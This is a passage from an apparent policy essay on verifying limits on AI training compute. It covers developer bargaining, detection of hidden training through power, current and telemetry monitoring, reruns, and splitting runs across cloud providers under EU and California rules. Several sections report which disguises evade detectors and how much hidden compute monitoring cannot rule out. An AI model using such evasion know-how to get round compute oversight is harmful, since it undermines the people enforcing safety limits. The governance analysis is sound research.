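A leader could also share knowledge in exchange for restraint. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution*, a lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear technology.

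Paying the laggard may not work as well as sharing knowledge with it, because the leader could stop yearly payments once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up. A laggard that expected this would refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks its promise, which gives the leader a reason to keep it. *The IAEA Solution* finds that such a bargain can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

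When the rewards for winning are high, the leader and the laggard can reach a deal only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader that is far ahead doesn't need a deal, and a laggard that is close behind may prefer to try to win.

In AI, it is hard to find knowledge that is valuable to the laggard but doesn't help it do what it has promised not to do. More efficient training methods would be a poor choice because they would let it build a dangerous model without exceeding the compute limit. Methods for testing models or protecting them from theft are safer to share, though they may not be valuable enough to persuade the laggard to hold back.

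### A developer slightly ahead of its rival

Suppose a developer is slightly ahead of its only rival and has chosen the smaller run from the earlier calculation. That option is worth 37 + 37*p*, where *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, so each percentage point increase in *p* adds 0.37 units. The developer now has to decide what to tell the rival.

If it says nothing, *p* stays at 0.60 unless the rival discovers the run. Suppose the chance of discovery is 30% and the rival would take the secrecy as a sign of bad faith, which would lower *p* to 0.40. The average value of *p* is then 0.54. The other probabilities in the table are also assumptions.

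| What the developer reveals | Chance that the rival holds back | Value to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.54 | 57.0 |
| Only its precautions | 0.57 | 58.1 |
| The run and its size | 0.64 | 60.7 |
| Its lead | 0.50 | 55.5 |

With these figures, the developer should reveal the run and its size unless doing so would expose secrets worth more than about 2.6 units, in which case it should reveal only its precautions. Disclosure is better because the rival might have found the run anyway, and learning that it is small removes the fear of something bigger. If the rival had no chance of finding the run, silence would be worth 59.2 units, only 1.5 less than disclosure. If the rival suspected nothing and an announcement would provoke it into starting its own run, the developer would do better to stay silent, though a regulator might still have good reason to require a report.

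Revealing the lead is the worst choice here because the lead is small, and a rival that learns it is almost level may cut its precautions to get ahead. *Demonstrating Restraint* describes a further risk, that one state may take extreme preventive action against another whose AI it sees as a severe threat. Revealing the lead would be less dangerous if the outcome depended so much on luck that cutting precautions would gain the rival little.

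Precautions alone reassure the rival only slightly, because they don't reveal how large the run is. The developer should also choose which precautions to describe. Strong protection against theft slows the developer very little, but if it announces that it will spend six months testing its model, a close rival learns how long it has to overtake.

The developer can still tell a regulator in confidence about its lead. If there were a 5% chance that the information would leak and lower *p* from 0.64 to 0.50, the expected loss would be about 0.26 units. Disclosure is well worth that loss if the government uses the time to prepare for what the model can do.

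## Checking a rival's declared computing sites

Suppose the rival declares a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents and says it uses the chips only to answer customers' questions. If it secretly used all of them for training, it could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about 29 days. A monitor, such as an inspectorate that both sides accept, has to check whether the chips are being used as the rival says and whether the declaration covers all the chips and all their working time. Even if the rival truthfully accounted for half the chips, it could use the other half to finish the same run in 58 days.

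Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification that could eventually answer these questions. The three technical layers are security features built into the chips, devices that tap the network cables, and sensors that measure physical signs such as power. The other three depend on people, including whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. A rival that defeated one layer would still have to defeat the others, but engineers have yet to build or stress-test some of the technology.

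The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things monitors can verify today or in the near future. This assessment is about right for the amount but optimistic for the allocation.

| Method | Is the declared use true? | Is all the compute accounted for? | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips | Can't tell | Shows how many chips are present, but not how busy they are | Works now |
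| Power meter for the whole site | Can detect large training runs | Only roughly | Tests on simulated data |
| Current sensors on chips | Can detect training | Only for chips with a sensor | Laboratory prototype |
| Chip telemetry | Can detect training | Only for chips that report | Readings exist, but no tamper-resistant way to collect them from a hostile owner |
| Network taps and reruns | Yes, for the sampled work | Only with a further check on spare capacity | Designs, with no known prototype that is strict enough |
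| Cryptographic proofs | Yes, in principle | No | Not yet practical for frontier training |

### Counting the chips

Inspectors can compare the serial numbers of the chips at a site with the owner's list, and they don't need to check every one. If the rival has moved 1% of the listed chips elsewhere, a random sample of 300 from the list has a 95% chance of including at least one that is missing. This sample can't include unlisted chips, so to find those, inspectors have to search the rooms and check whether the site's power and cooling match the declared number of chips.

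The number of chips at a site limits how much computing it can do. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would take about eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a monitor enforcing a training limit of that size may not need any other check there unless the rival could combine the site with others. A site with 100,000 would need further checks, because an inspector can't tell what chips are computing by looking at them.

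### The rhythm of a training run

During the training of a large model, thousands of chips usually process a batch of data together, then exchange their results before starting the next batch. Power use drops by roughly 30% during the exchange, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Chips that serve customers handle requests that arrive and finish at different times, so their combined power use normally lacks this steady rhythm.

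Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect the rhythm of training. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts, because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or the network is congested. A simple test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

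They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. Their program cuts a five-minute power record into overlapping 16-second frames and measures the strength of each frequency in each frame. It then finds the strongest path whose frequency changes only slowly from frame to frame, and raises an alarm if the path's average strength is high enough.

Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm level so that 1% of records without a large training run would trigger it. At that level, the program detected between 96% and 100% of the records with one, depending on how much the rhythm drifted. A modest meter is enough, provided it takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the program detected only a third of the records with a large training run.

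All these records came from a computer model of a data centre. The training part of the model uses published measurements, but nobody has checked it closely against records from whole sites, because companies keep those private. The researchers devised the part that represents serving customers themselves and haven't compared it with real records at all. If serving real customers has more rhythm than the model assumes, the false alarm rate will be above 1%.

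Some permitted work also gives a site's power use a rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention servers that only process prompts, bulk evaluations of a model, and the circuits that regulate a chip's own power. Gravitational-wave researchers keep a catalogue of the signals their instruments produce, and a monitor could keep a similar one for each site. The rhythm also doesn't reveal the size of a training run, which matters if the site is allowed to do small runs. Equipment that smooths a site's power use for the grid could remove the rhythm altogether, so the monitor has to choose carefully where to put the meter.

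The researchers also tested eight ways an operator who knew how the program worked might disguise a run. Only one hid many runs, and its strongest version went undetected in 73% of five-minute records. But over a full day the program caught 87% of those runs, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day of monitoring. In a test with a very small language model, the disguise required 93% more compute to reach the same result, though the extra compute needed for a frontier model could be quite different.

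### Measuring the current to a chip

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current supplied to a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI work, while it was idle, training a model or running one. He measured the current with a Rogowski coil, a sensor that fits around a cable. He then fitted a program only to the permitted work, idling and running a model, and had it flag anything that didn't match. The program therefore doesn't need an example of every way to disguise training.

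The program flagged at least 99.9% of the short recording segments that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. In another test, forbidden training alternated with declared work, and the program detected all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The sensor missed none of the 188 episodes, but its long-run miss rate could still be as high as about 1.6%, if the episodes were independent. The false-alarm rate is much less certain. A single false alarm in 8.8 hours is compatible with a true rate as high as one every hour and a half or as low as one every two weeks. At the observed rate, separate sensors on 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a large site would need some way to combine their signals.

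The method also depends on an honest reference recording of the declared work. An incomplete recording is easy to notice because it causes false alarms. When Kimpson left out idling, for example, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the GPU was idle. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, the program may learn to treat training as normal. It can then miss hidden training while raising no alarm on declared work, just as it would at an honest site. The monitor therefore has to control what the chips do during the recording, which is much harder than fitting a sensor to a cable.

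### Telemetry from the chips

Nvidia's chips already report telemetry, or data about their own operation, such as power use, temperature and how busy they are. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine of these readings every second during 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU. Their program told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of records that contained no training. The readings don't include the model's weights or training data, so an operator gives away fewer secrets by sharing them.

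The researchers then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the program to recognise them. After training on examples of a disguise, the program caught every case of it. The researchers designed the hardest disguises with full knowledge of an earlier version of the program, and some of these initially escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After retraining on similar disguises but not on the one being tested, the program caught between 43% and 87% of cases.

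Those low figures come from work on single GPUs. When training was spread across several GPUs, the program detected at least 99.6% of it, even when it was disguised in ways new to the program. This is encouraging because large runs need many chips. However, the largest machines in the study had only eight GPUs, while frontier runs use tens of thousands.

Whether telemetry is useful now depends on who owns the chips. A cloud company could use it to check its customers, who don't control the underlying machines. But a rival that owns its site could send the monitor false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would then need tamper-resistant readings, a secure channel to send them through, and protection for the monitoring software itself. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) say in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that the necessary protections don't yet exist.

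### How much computing a power meter can miss

That paper also covers whether a power meter can limit the amount of hidden computing, whatever the work is. Every operation uses energy, but the energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, and a meter outside the chip can't measure any of these. An operator could therefore do its declared work more efficiently than the monitor expects and use the saved energy for undeclared work.

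Using measurements from Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100, Kimpson and colleagues calculated the most hidden work that a power record could fail to rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work might use a simpler format that the chip processes faster. This worst case assumes that every unknown quantity takes the value most helpful to a cheat, which may not be possible on a real machine. Under a more realistic schedule, hidden work could still reach 0.41 of the machine's capacity. If the monitor could rerun the declared work and observe the chips' operating conditions, the limit fell as low as 0.059.

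These fractions can make a large difference to a rule based on 10^26 FLOP. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 29 days. If the A100 results applied to them, hiding 0.41 of those operations would allow a secret run to just cross the limit in a month, while hiding 0.059 would stretch that to more than six months. The comparison is only rough, because an operation in a simpler number format contributes less to training. Still, it suggests that a power meter is better for detecting a large run than for proving how much computing has taken place.

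### Rerunning samples of declared work

A monitor can check a declaration more directly by repeating some of the work. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system of this kind, which broadly works as follows:

1. Taps on the network cables copy data that enters or leaves the computers.
2. The operator commits to a record of the work by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint of it. If the operator later changes the record, the fingerprint no longer matches.
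3. The monitor chooses parts of the record at random.
4. Other computers repeat those parts and compare the results.

Suppose the record of a training run has 1,000 parts and 5% of them are false. A monitor that repeats 60 parts chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false part, and uses about 6% of the original computing. If only one part is false, the chance falls to 6%. Even when the record is honest, the repeated results may differ slightly from it, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order. The monitor therefore has to accept small differences, but not differences large enough to hide false work.

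The rerun needs access to the model and data, which the rival won't want to hand over. In the proposed system, the rerun takes place in a separate environment that can release only a report in an agreed format. The monitor needs this environment to report accurately, and the operator needs it to keep everything else secret. Neither has to trust the other's digital equipment, because different machines repeat and cross-check the work and both sides can inspect the analogue parts.

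Even a perfect rerun shows only that the declared work took place. The chips might have done something else as well. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers this problem for sites that are supposed only to run finished models for users. Its author would want at least one of three safeguards before being confident that checks at such sites would substantially slow training:

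- proof that accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation or memory
- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a hidden run can't keep its progress
- rerunning outputs so precisely that less than 0.01% of the capacity to send hidden data remains

The author knew of no prototype that met any of these standards. Rerunning the declared work is still useful alongside a power meter, because it helps establish how much energy that work should use and so leaves less of the measured energy unexplained.

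### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, a developer might prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the model's weights secret. This would make checking much more acceptable to developers that fear exposing their methods.

Producing such a proof currently takes far more computing than the work it proves, so it is impractical for a frontier training run. The system overview proposes replacing reruns with these proofs only "if and when they become viable". Faster proofs wouldn't solve every problem. Proofs of training depend on the operator's cooperation, as Kimpson and colleagues point out, and a "hollow" model can pass some proofs about running a model while using little computing. A valid proof about one job also doesn't show what the neighbouring chips were doing.

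A simpler technology, confidential computing, is already available on H100s and some newer Nvidia chips. The chip encrypts data going to and from it, blocks the rest of the computer from reading the data it is working on, and signs a statement about the software it is running. This may be enough for work that isn't very sensitive. For a frontier model, both sides would have to trust that a government with physical access to the chip couldn't extract its secrets.

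### What an alarm is worth

Even an accurate monitoring system produces mostly false alarms if hidden training is rare enough. If one five-minute record in 1,000 contains hidden training, then 100 of every 100,000 records do. The power meter with a 96% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 96 of those 100, along with 999 of the other 99,900. Only 96 of the 1,095 alarms, or about 9%, would be correct.

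| Share of records with hidden training | Chance that an alarm is correct |
|---|---|
| 40% | 98% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

The same alarm therefore justifies different conclusions at different sites. If the developer already had good reason to think there was a 40% chance that a particular site was training, one alarm would make it almost certain. In routine monitoring of many sites that usually comply, one alarm would justify little more than another look. With 288 five-minute periods in a day, a 1% false-alarm rate means almost three false alarms a day at a single innocent site, so an agreement that treated each one as a breach would soon collapse.

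A second alarm at the same site is often weak evidence of hidden training, because false alarms at one site often have the same cause. If the two records were independent, a second alarm would raise the chance of hidden training from 9% to 90%. But suppose half of the false alarms come from permitted work with a steady rhythm, which will set off the program every time. A second alarm then raises the chance only to about 15%, and further alarms from the same meter add little.

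Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by adding up evidence over many records and reporting a run only when the total is strong enough. This gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day. If a site hid training on one day in 1,000, only about half of the test's alarms would be correct. The monitor would then need another kind of evidence, such as a rerun of the work declared for that day or an unannounced visit. A harmless job that draws power in the same rhythm as training can trigger repeated alarms from a power meter, but it should pass a rerun.

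### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Some recent proposals would check how a company divides up all its compute instead of looking for individual runs. One is *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Under this proposal, companies would regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and customers. Independent auditors would check that the computing they can observe matches the report, and that the company has no computing they can't observe.

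Lifland argues that almost any rule short of switching off the chips needs these checks. Even if a rule only requires approval before a large training run, a company could do an unapproved run on unmonitored compute. He also thinks delaying training runs isn't enough by itself, because researchers would keep finding better methods during the delay and progress might jump once the runs went ahead. He describes his confidence in these arguments as medium.

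Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the disclosures could work. A company would log the chip type, time and chip-hours for every job. For research, the log would also record the job's owner, code and data. For customer use, it would record the account, the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of that text was later used in training. The company would convert the totals into a common unit such as H100-equivalents and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks.

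In one example, a company spends 64% of its compute on research into AI capabilities and 19% on serving customers. Another 2% serves customers but also feeds back into training. The rest is used for safeguards and other research or sits idle. If the company agreed to slow down, it might reduce the capabilities share to 20% and use more than half its compute for customers.

Companies already publish much rougher figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of the year went to serving customers. But the filing reports spending in dollars, covers six months at a time, and doesn't separate safety research from work on more capable models.

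Dean and Larsen think a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method. They estimate in their proposal that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%, but this figure was not measured in an audit. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, the margin is wide for a rule about single runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 6% of that could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about four weeks. The disclosures are therefore better for checking whether a company has made a large cut in its research than whether it has kept each run below a limit.

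It is also hard to decide which research counts. Dean and Larsen include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit they have no precise definition. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might be classed as either capabilities or safety research. A company under a 20% cap has a reason to choose the label that leaves it more room, and its staff may do so without thinking of it as cheating.

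To help outsiders judge the labels, the company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it says don't improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of that compute had the wrong label, there would be about a 96% chance that the sample included at least one mislabelled project, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

The auditors need enough independence to report what they find. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* found in October 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over whole reports. Both companies choose their own evaluators. Compute auditors would face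 the same pressure over what they publish if the companies they checked could replace them.

Dean and Larsen want companies to make the disclosures in documents such as financial reports, where false statements carry legal penalties. Executives might still lie, or staff might mislead them. But a chief executive who is personally liable for the figures has a good reason to check them before signing.

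### The sites outside the declaration

Every method in this section depends on access to a site or to records of its work. A monitor can't put a meter on a building it doesn't know about, and an audit of declared chips won't reveal undeclared chips elsewhere. Missing chips at a declared site may suggest that an undeclared site exists, but they don't show where it is.

This limits how much confidence even perfect monitoring can provide. In the earlier example, the developer is 60% sure its rival is holding back, and the remaining 40% is again assumed to divide into a 25% chance of a run at a declared site and a 15% chance of one at a hidden site. If perfect monitors find nothing at the declared sites, the developer can rule out the 25%, and its confidence that the rival is holding back rises to 60/75, or 80%.

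That is just below the 0.82 at which the developer should hold back completely instead of doing the smaller run. Finding nothing in the earlier search for hidden sites, which had a 70% chance of success, alone raised the credence only to 0.67. With both results, the developer's credence would be 0.93, and it should hold back.

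## Runs divided among many sites and companies

A monitor can know about every site involved in a training run and still not realise that the run is over the limit. Several data centres, cloud companies or volunteers' computers can each do part of the work and exchange results during training. If a rule applies only to sites that perform more than 10^26 FLOP, a run divided this way may never trigger it.

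Developers have ordinary, lawful reasons to divide a run. One site may not have enough power or free chips, and a company may already rent from several cloud providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls a run across several clusters "distributed" and one that relies on community contributions "decentralised". It notes that policy discussions often confuse the two. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, for example, uses "decentralized" for a single developer's run across several data centres. The distinction matters for responsibility because a developer that spreads a run over rented sites is still in charge of it, while a volunteer project may have no one in charge.

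### Five providers and one run

Suppose training runs are limited to 10^26 FLOP, and a developer rents chips from five cloud providers for one run. Each provider hosts 3 × 10^25 FLOP of the work at a single site. The run totals 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50% over the limit, but each provider's share is only 30% of the limit. Even if all five kept perfect records and monitors checked every site, only the developer might know that the run was too large.

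Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, use the term "compute structuring" for splitting or altering work to avoid regulation. American banking law has a similar offence. Banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and a customer who divides a deposit to avoid the report commits a crime. The crime depends on intent, so a shopkeeper who happens to deposit $9,000 a day is not guilty of it. With AI training, it would be hard to prove why a developer used five providers. A simpler rule would let developers divide runs for any reason, as long as they declare the total compute.

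### What to count

A rule-maker can attach the duty to the site, the run, the model or the developer.

| Unit | What counts towards the limit | In the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Computation at one facility | 3 × 10^25 at each, under the limit | Misses divided runs |
| Run | One training process, wherever it takes place | 1.5 × 10^26, over the limit | Misses later training |
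| Model | The original run and all later training | 1.5 × 10^26 or more | Someone has to keep count when the model changes hands |
| Developer | All its training over a period | 1.5 × 10^26 or more | Treats many small runs like one large one |

Whether a limit applies to each run or each model matters when a developer trains in stages. A run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP followed by 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning produces a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, although neither stage passes 10^26. Counting all of the developer's training compute would catch this, but it would also catch a developer that trained fifteen unrelated models with 10^25 FLOP each. That total is more useful for the compute-allocation disclosures described earlier than for a limit on single runs.

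Sites are the easiest unit to inspect, but a limit on large runs would probably work best if it counted training compute by model and used site records as evidence. The developer would then have to know the planned total, each provider would have to know its own share, and anyone who trains the model further would have to know how much training it has already had.

### Later training and modified models

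The European Union counts training compute separately for each model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count from the start of a model's large pre-training run and include all later training by the same provider or on its behalf. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the European market, so a firm that only rents out chips wouldn't normally be one. The provider has to estimate the total compute before the large run starts. If it expects to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it should keep counting in case later training pushes the total over the threshold.

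The compute count covers much more than the main training run. A provider that merges several models into one counts the compute used to train each of them. If it generates 100 private samples of training data and keeps ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one. Excluding the parent's training could leave most of the compute behind a small but capable model uncounted.

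A different company that modifies the model normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the example, that threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But if the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the EU classes the model as posing systemic risk, the threshold drops to a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A company that used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model would therefore be below the threshold if it knew the original figure, but well above it if it could neither find out nor estimate that figure. The lower threshold is sensible because it gives the modifier a reason to ask how much compute was originally used.

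The one-third test still has a gap because it applies to each modifier's compute separately. If five companies in turn each added 3 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 10^26, the total would reach 2.5 × 10^26, though none of them would have used more than a third of the original amount. However, the test is only indicative, and the Commission ultimately asks whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. In later answers to common questions, described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission also considers how much operational control the modifier has.

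California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also counts later training together with the original run towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. But according to the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute on the model. A company that adds 3 × 10^25 operations to another company's 1.5 × 10^26 model is therefore probably not a frontier developer, even if the resulting model is dangerous. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to a California Assembly analysis.

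SB 53 would cover the developer that rents from five providers, because that developer uses all the compute itself. The law is less clear about five companies that pool their own chips for a joint run, with each contributing 3 × 10^25 operations. SB 53 combines the revenue of affiliated companies to decide which developers count as large, but has no similar rule for their compute. A court might decide that a company directing the whole run had "used" all of it. Under the EU guidelines, which address joint projects more directly, the coordinator is usually the model's provider, although in some cases the consortium itself might be.

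### Records from cloud providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that cloud companies act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators. The companies would protect the systems they host, keep records, check what customers do and act on violations. The paper argues that they could do much of this with non-confidential information they largely already have, which can indicate how much compute a customer uses and whether it is for large-scale training.

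The provider first checks which company is renting its chips and who controls that company. It can also report large jobs to a regulator. The table lists the limits of each scheme when competitors do not share their data.

| Scheme | What it reveals in the example | What it needs from competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Who rents the chips at one provider | Nothing, but the customer may use another company name elsewhere |
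| Reports to a regulator | Up to five separate jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP | Reports in the same unit, covering the same period |
| Matching records across providers | One customer with a total of 1.5 × 10^26 | Records from at least four of the five |
| Chip registry | Who owns the chips and where they are | Accurate entries from every large owner and seller |

The reporting threshold for providers has to be well below the limit on runs. In the example, the regulator would receive no reports if providers reported only jobs above 10^26 FLOP, but five if they reported jobs above 2 × 10^25. With the lower threshold, any run over 10^26 divided among five providers would produce at least one report, because five shares of 2 × 10^25 or less can't add up to more than 10^26. Lowering the threshold further would catch runs divided among more providers but produce more reports about permitted work.

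Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* suggests that the government run an information-sharing programme between cloud providers, so that a malicious customer can't avoid detection by splitting its training among them. Providers would reasonably want to keep their records from competitors, so each could send a customer's identity and total computing use to an official body that told the others nothing unless the combined total passed the limit.

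Voluntary matching would be unreliable. Records from three of the five providers add up to only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, so four must take part before the total passes 10^26. If each provider had an independent 80% chance of joining, at least four would join only about 74% of the time, or 34% if each had a 60% chance. A regulator with incomplete records should treat their sum as a minimum. It can also require the customer to name all its providers and state the total, with a penalty for lying, and then check that statement against the records it has.

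Even complete records may not distinguish one run from many. A customer that used 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP across five providers could have trained one large model or fifteen smaller ones. A rule could help by requiring the developer to give each large run a reference number and pass it to every provider. A dishonest developer might give each provider a different number, but investigators could later compare the five false statements. Seferis and Fist's favourable conclusion about detecting structured work depends on assumptions about what cloud providers can see, so it is less reassuring about developers that own their chips and would have to report on themselves.

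A chip registry would fill part of that gap. Owners and sellers would record where chips are and report each transfer, so a regulator could ask about a site that appeared in no cloud provider's records. But the regulator would lose track of chips that went to any large seller or country outside the registry.

### A harmless part of a harmful run

Cloud providers also participate in the run. Suppose that runs above 10^26 FLOP are dangerous and that five providers each supply 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would be harmless by itself, to a run of 1.5 × 10^26. If one provider withdrew and nobody replaced it, the run would still reach 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. If two withdrew, it would reach only 9 × 10^25. Each provider can truthfully say that its own withdrawal wouldn't have kept the run under the limit, although any two withdrawals would have.

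In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit discusses a more extreme case in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together they cause agony, yet no victim would feel any difference if one torturer stopped. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it harms nobody by itself. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues from people's intentions to a similar conclusion, that they are accountable for a harm they intentionally join in causing, whether or not their own part made a difference.

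Neither argument settles what a provider owes when it doesn't know it is supplying part of a larger run. Parfit's torturers know what they are doing together, but a cloud company that rents out chips for what looks like a modest job intends only to serve a customer. If the company had no way of learning about the other four providers, it is hard to see what the company did wrong.

But a provider can usually ask the customer how large the whole run is. Kiesewetter's standard, under which an agent is responsible for the evidence a proper inquiry would have given it, fits this case well. Suppose a provider thinks there is a 2% chance that a job of this size belongs to an undeclared run over the limit, that such a run would do expected harm of 200 units, and that asking would stop it half the time. Asking then prevents 2 units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if the burden of asking is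 less than 2 units. One question about the run's total size is a very small burden, while investigating every customer's business might be a burden of far more than 2 units.

A contributor to a large run should therefore at least ask how large the whole run is and who is responsible for it. It should also keep its own records and refuse to help conceal the run. If the customer won't answer, the provider has new evidence, and going ahead is harder to excuse. If the customer gives a convincing but false answer, the provider isn't to blame for believing it.

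A provider that learns partway through that its work is part of a run over the limit should withdraw and tell the regulator. In the example, the run would stay over the limit if the provider only withdrew, but a warning could lead other providers to withdraw too. The usual excuse that a competitor would have taken the work is weaker after a warning, because the competitor would then know what it was joining.

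Volunteers who lend a home computer to a project can do less, because they can't audit it and may contribute only a millionth of its computing. They can still choose a project that publishes the total computing it plans to use and names the people in charge.

### One coordinator or shared duties

The best argument for holding only the coordinator responsible is that only the coordinator knows the run's total compute. It planned the run, chose the providers and can stop the work. A duty on the providers to keep the whole run below 10^26 FLOP would require them to control a total they can't see. It would also expose their customers' business and might drive small contributors away from harmless projects.

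Sharing the duty can even make it less likely that anyone checks the total. Suppose a coordinator with sole responsibility would check it properly 90% of the time. If five providers shared the responsibility, each might assume that another had checked and do so only 30% of the time. If they acted independently, the chance that at least one checked would be 83%.

Those who favour shared duties can reply that a coordinator may lie, be in another country or not exist. A rule that relies only on the coordinator's declaration fails when the coordinator is breaking the limit, which is the case that matters most. Contributors have independent records that others can use to test the declaration, and they profit from the run, so it seems fair to ask them to bear some of the burden of checking it. If only the coordinator were responsible, contributors would also have a financial reason not to ask awkward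 questions.

These arguments support giving the coordinator and the contributors different duties. The coordinator should be responsible for the total, the declaration and the decision to stop. Each contributor should be responsible for keeping its own records, asking about the total and acting properly if it learns that something is wrong. Assigning each contributor specific tasks also makes them less likely to rely on one another, because a regulator can see which one failed to ask. If a project has no coordinator, the rule should require it to appoint one before its total passes a stated level.

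### Safeguards against hidden networks

Customer records do not cover chips that nobody has declared. Two studies, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* and MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), find that training over many small sites is possible at extra cost, and both call for countermeasures.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superhuman AI until people can do it safely. Member countries would begin by finding and tracking a very large share of existing AI chips, leaving few for a hidden network. This would be difficult because Epoch AI estimates that its search of public information has located less than half of the world's AI compute. Governments could find more by requiring records from sellers and owners.

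The agreement would also require the owners of even small clusters to register them. It originally defined these clusters by their computing speed and network connections. MIRI has since added a memory limit, because training a large model requires memory as well as speed. A cluster over either the speed or the memory limit would have to register. MIRI estimates that the change would make a secret network more expensive and easier to detect, based on a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to networks larger than anyone has tried. The agreement also provides for inspections of suspicious sites, and evidence from one site might lead inspectors to the others.

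A large hidden network would need many people to install and maintain it, and any of them might report it. If 100 people understood its purpose and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. With only 20 such people, the chance would be 18%. Technicians who see one ordinary-looking room may have nothing to report unless they know what to look for, so training and a simple way to ask questions are useful alongside rewards for reporting.

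MIRI's agreement would offer rewards and legal protection to researchers who reported secret work. SB 53 already protects employees of frontier developers who are responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for developers. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

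These protections don't extend to the staff of a company that only hosts part of a run. California's general whistleblower law may protect a cloud technician who reports a legal violation, but perhaps not one who reports a danger that involves no violation. For divided runs, a better rule would protect anyone, including contractors and volunteers, who reports in good faith that a job seems to belong to a larger undeclared run. They shouldn't have to know the run's total size, since hardly anyone outside the coordinator's staff would.

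## Writing the obligation into law, treaties and company policy

Some duties apply whatever a developer's rivals do. Others weaken if rivals are less careful, and a few are duties that rivals owe one another. Current laws, company policies and a draft treaty provide examples of each.

### Laws that ignore what rivals do

The European Union's AI Act gives providers two weeks to notify the Commission of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and a rival's secret training run does not excuse missing that deadline. Such a model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", although its provider can argue that it is an exception.

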